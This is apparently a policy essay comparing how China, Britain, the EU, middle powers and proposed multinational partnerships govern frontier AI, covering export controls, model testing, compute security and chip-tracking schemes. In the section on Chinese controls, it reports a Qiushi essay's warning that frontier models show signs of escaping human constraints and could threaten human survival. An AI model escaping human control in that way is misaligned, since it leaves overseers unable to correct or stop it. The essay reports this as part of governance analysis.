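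Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so in that respect the Chinese offer is better than anything in the American exports program. But access to later versions depends on what Beijing lets its companies publish.

The American critics Wong and Fedasiuk argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that Beijing has treated model safety above all as a matter of regime security. For example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. The article is openly about American competitiveness, but its point still matters to buyers in countries such as Indonesia, because a Chinese safety certificate might show that a model gives the approved answer on Taiwan without showing that it refuses to hack a power grid.

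### Chinese controls on Chinese AI

On November 3, 2026, China's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a model, from its data and computing power to its use. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under supervision. ifeng doesn't report a date for the law or whether the standards will cover the theft of model weights.

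China already has some strict rules. Since November 2025, it has required operators of critical information infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within an hour. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government also updated its AI safety guidelines in September 2026.

Two weeks after Wang's announcement, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a much more alarming text. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could come to threaten human survival. It reports AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026. It also warns that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

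The remedies are much milder. In a follow-up on November 27, Qiushi recommended starting with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, while holding long-term talks on autonomous weapons. Most governments would find that order easy to accept, but it would be a slow response if models really are slipping out of human control.

The essay also blames "individual countries" for imposing unilateral export controls on AI, though China had proposed its own a month earlier. On October 16, two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry called the draft routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes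 Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account affiliated with state television as saying that the draft also covers sensitive uses and computing power. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish models and license them abroad. Fortune's headline, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), was premature because the draft was open for public comment until November 15.

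Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that only moving the technology abroad, for example by installing a model on a foreign server, would count as an export. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's order in June treated a foreigner's use of Fable as an export. On this point, the Chinese draft is closer to traditional American export law than the American order was.

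These controls could give Beijing a say over which countries get its next models, but export licensing doesn't protect those models from hackers. Little is public about how Chinese laboratories guard unreleased weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, which suggests that the authorities worry about insiders at least as much as American companies do.

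China has a bigger gap abroad, where it has published no plan for protecting the computing power its companies use. Those companies train models in Southeast Asian data centers, and Beijing itself told buyers of H200 chips to keep most of them outside the mainland. It has therefore chosen to leave valuable computing power where other governments can seize it or cut it off. China would struggle to defend a cluster in Malaysia by force, but it could negotiate legal guarantees with the Malaysian government. Those guarantees couldn't override the American rule on rented chips.

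### What testing can and can't secure for Britain

Britain has the strongest public testing program of any government, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind belongs to an American company, and nearly all the other models AISI tests come from the United States.

Testing gives British officials early warning, lets them check a developer's claims and helps them get weak safeguards fixed. It also makes Britain worth consulting, which probably helped the country regain early access in October.

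Britain's AISI can test a model well and find that it is dangerous, but it can't stop an American company from selling it. Nor can it stop Washington from withdrawing a model that British hospitals have come to use, or guard weights on a server in Virginia. Keeping a licensed copy of the weights in Britain would not fully protect against a withdrawal, because the June order barred foreigners from the models wherever they were, and an operator who ignored such an order would risk losing future American chips and models.

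Britain also has little computing power of its own. Its best-known public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which would need about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations. OpenAI planned a site in northeast England with 8,000 to 31,000 chips but paused the project in April 2026. Zhou attributes the pause to industrial electricity prices about four times those in the United States and to waits of three to eight years for a grid connection. The government has some control over the connection waits.

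Britain does better on physical protection at home. In September 2024 the government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure, so operators can expect priority help from the security agencies in an emergency. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed cybersecurity regulation for most large data centers, requiring operators to submit a first report within 24 hours of a serious incident. Neither measure covers British-owned computing abroad or provides air defenses.

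Britain's agreements with Washington are loose. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together. The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 promised closer cooperation between their testing centers, but it wasn't binding, and Washington suspended work on it that December during a trade dispute. Britain later signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, which doesn't guarantee access to models either. British ministers could offer continued testing in return for firmer terms.

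On state use, Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France also lead the Pall Mall Process, which produced a voluntary code for governments on commercial hacking tools in 2025. Extending that code to hacking by AI agents would take little effort from Britain and wouldn't need American permission.

### The European Union's legal duties

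The EU has a kind of binding rule that the United States lacks. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American Diffusion Rule, and 100,000 H100 chips could reach it in about three days. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

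The duties apply to any company that sells such a model in the EU, including an American company that keeps its weights in Texas. A European regulator can therefore demand better security at a lab whose own government offers only voluntary help.

The EU's requirement for "adequate" security is weak. A code of practice that developers can use to show compliance asks them to protect against insiders, non-state attackers and any other attackers they expect. That is close to RAND's security level 3, which isn't enough to stop a state hacking agency. The code also gives developers up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. These gaps are mainly a matter of choice, because the EU could raise the standard and shorten the deadline.

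The EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the EU couldn't simply legislate to restrain their intelligence agencies. It has, however, imposed sanctions on foreign hackers for years.

Europe also has to consider how to defend its data centers. Zhou describes a 75-megawatt center at Mäntsälä in Finland, built by the Dutch company Nebius for about 60,000 chips. Cold air, clean power and a market for waste heat make it an excellent location, but it is less than 200 kilometers from Russia. NATO's mutual-defense promise protects it far better than anything in EU law, though sabotage that nobody can quickly trace would be harder to deter than an open attack.

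The EU is also paying for public computing. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, is already running. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, backed by a €20 billion fund, and in January 2026 its governments changed the law on joint supercomputing to cover them. A 2027 opening looks optimistic. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, an ordinary data center in Germany takes 42 months, though a site that already has power could be quicker.

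The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve such a law, which commonly takes more than a year. More data centers would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign sites, but the new centers would still depend mostly on American chips.

### What national programs buy

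Canada, France, South Korea and the Emirates have all decided to pay for computing power at home or attract others who will.

Canada announced a five-year, C$2 billion program in 2024. That is about half the price of the world's leading cluster in 2025, so Canada can use it to support universities and companies but can't expect to train a frontier model alone. France has nuclear power and Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer. In February 2025, France announced €109 billion of AI investment, mostly private, including Emirati money for a data center campus.

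South Korea has the strongest position of the four. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government. The government is also funding several teams to build Korean models. Nvidia relies on memory from two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Restricting the supply of that memory would hurt Korean companies badly, but because the government could do it, South Korea has reason to expect better treatment than a country that only buys chips.

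The United Arab Emirates has the largest AI infrastructure plans relative to its size but the least control over them, because the US government licenses the chips in stages and the sites are within range of Iranian attack.

Chips last only a few years, so a country with a stock of them at home still depends on imports in the long run. If the United States stopped exporting chips, South Korea could keep running the ones it has through several generations of foreign models, though it would fall further behind each year. Its chips would last long enough to get it through a sudden shutdown with an open-weight model as a backup.

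Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of control over their technology. The claim that a group of them could build a frontier model is harder to support.

### The Oxford blueprint

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue that a country without frontier AI must either depend on foreign systems or avoid them and become weaker. They argue that a partnership would offer a third option, because countries could share the cost of training. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split the bill for one. Inference costs rise with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own.

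The partnership would have a few core facilities, and members would contribute money, staff, data or computing power in return for access. Its appointed leaders could make quick decisions under the members' oversight. It would put much of its effort into new methods and reliability instead of trying to outspend American companies.

The G7 countries other than the United States start from a weak position. In October 2025, the clusters counted in the blueprint had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. Those 79,000 would need five to six weeks to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times as many operations, which would occupy all 79,000 for half a year. The five gigafactories could do this training in about a month if they had 500,000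 chips of that speed in total and worked together perfectly, but long distances between sites make training less efficient.

Money is the next obstacle. The blueprint projects these costs:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

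Each figure is for a single training run or cluster, and a leading developer may pay for several a year. The run costs leave out salaries. They could also be far too low, since Anthropic's chief executive has predicted runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the projection for that year. Even if the projections are right, the EU's €20 billion would buy roughly one leading cluster in 2028. A group of rich countries could afford more, but it would have to keep paying to stay at the frontier.

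Abecassis and colleagues admit that matching American or Chinese investment is not feasible in the short term, but they point to DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can make up some of the difference. They also admit that the project needs chips sold largely by American companies. This is the most serious objection, because a partnership meant to end its dependence on the United States would need export licenses from the US government, and a president who disliked the project could refuse them.

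The blueprint's evidence on talent is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left their home countries decades ago and may not want to return. Among the precedents the blueprint cites, Airbus succeeded, but ITER, the international fusion reactor, is many years late.

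The blueprint justifies spending tens of billions, even though good Chinese models are free, by predicting that governments will eventually stop their companies from publishing dangerous models. China's draft export controls make that more plausible, although DeepSeek and MiniMax have received permission to keep publishing. A model some months behind the leaders would still be worth having if no foreign government could withdraw it.

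That is a better reason for the project than reaching the frontier. The project would mainly help with allies' terms, and partly with where computing is located. The weights would become harder to protect, because more governments would want their own staff near them. The blueprint has little on how to vet those people or who would defend the core facilities.

### Belfield's allied partnership

In September 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a plan that includes the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines four institutions. Each country would first regulate large training runs at home. An international agency would then check those national systems, much as nuclear inspectors check reactors. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed these checks could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United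 States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together in facilities with extensive security.

The chip agreement is the nonproliferation part, and Belfield would introduce it in steps. Each advanced chip would get an identity number in a shared registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Auditors would inspect chips at random, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any that had gone missing. Later chips would have built-in security features, such as a way to check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply from a chip 1,000 kilometers farther away than its owner claims must arrive almost 7 milliseconds late.

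This could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of equipment on the nuclear control list has 6 to 59. But Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, research into training with fewer chips, and rival chip industries. Countries that failed the test would resent it, as many resent the nuclear treaty, and China might see it as hostile. Belfield replies that China is already cut off from advanced chips, and the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That reply was stronger in 2024, before Washington approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese companies without asking for such safeguards.

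Belfield compares the joint project with a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. The joint project ranks first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, but some of the reasoning is good. For example, an American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with a model that several allied governments helped to run, so rivals would have less reason to fear such an attack. No other proposal here does as much to limit states' use of AI.

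The model for sharing costs is the F-35 fighter program, in which partners that paid more got more work and earlier access. Belfield notes that the program is notorious for delays and overspending. It is also an uncomfortable precedent for allies who want independence, because Washington would probably make the final decisions about AI too. Allies could object, or leave and take their money and expertise. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten to withhold equipment or chips, but the three in Asia rely on American protection and would hesitate to do so.

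The June 2026 order makes "remote enforcement", one of Belfield's proposed chip features, much harder to accept. A chip with this feature would slow down or stop unless it kept receiving an approval code. This would be an excellent defense against smuggling, but it would also let whoever issued the codes switch off an ally's data center. Belfield also describes "multiparty control", under which a training run can't start until several parties approve it. If disabling a member's chips likewise required approval from more than one government, allies would have a protection that none of them has now.
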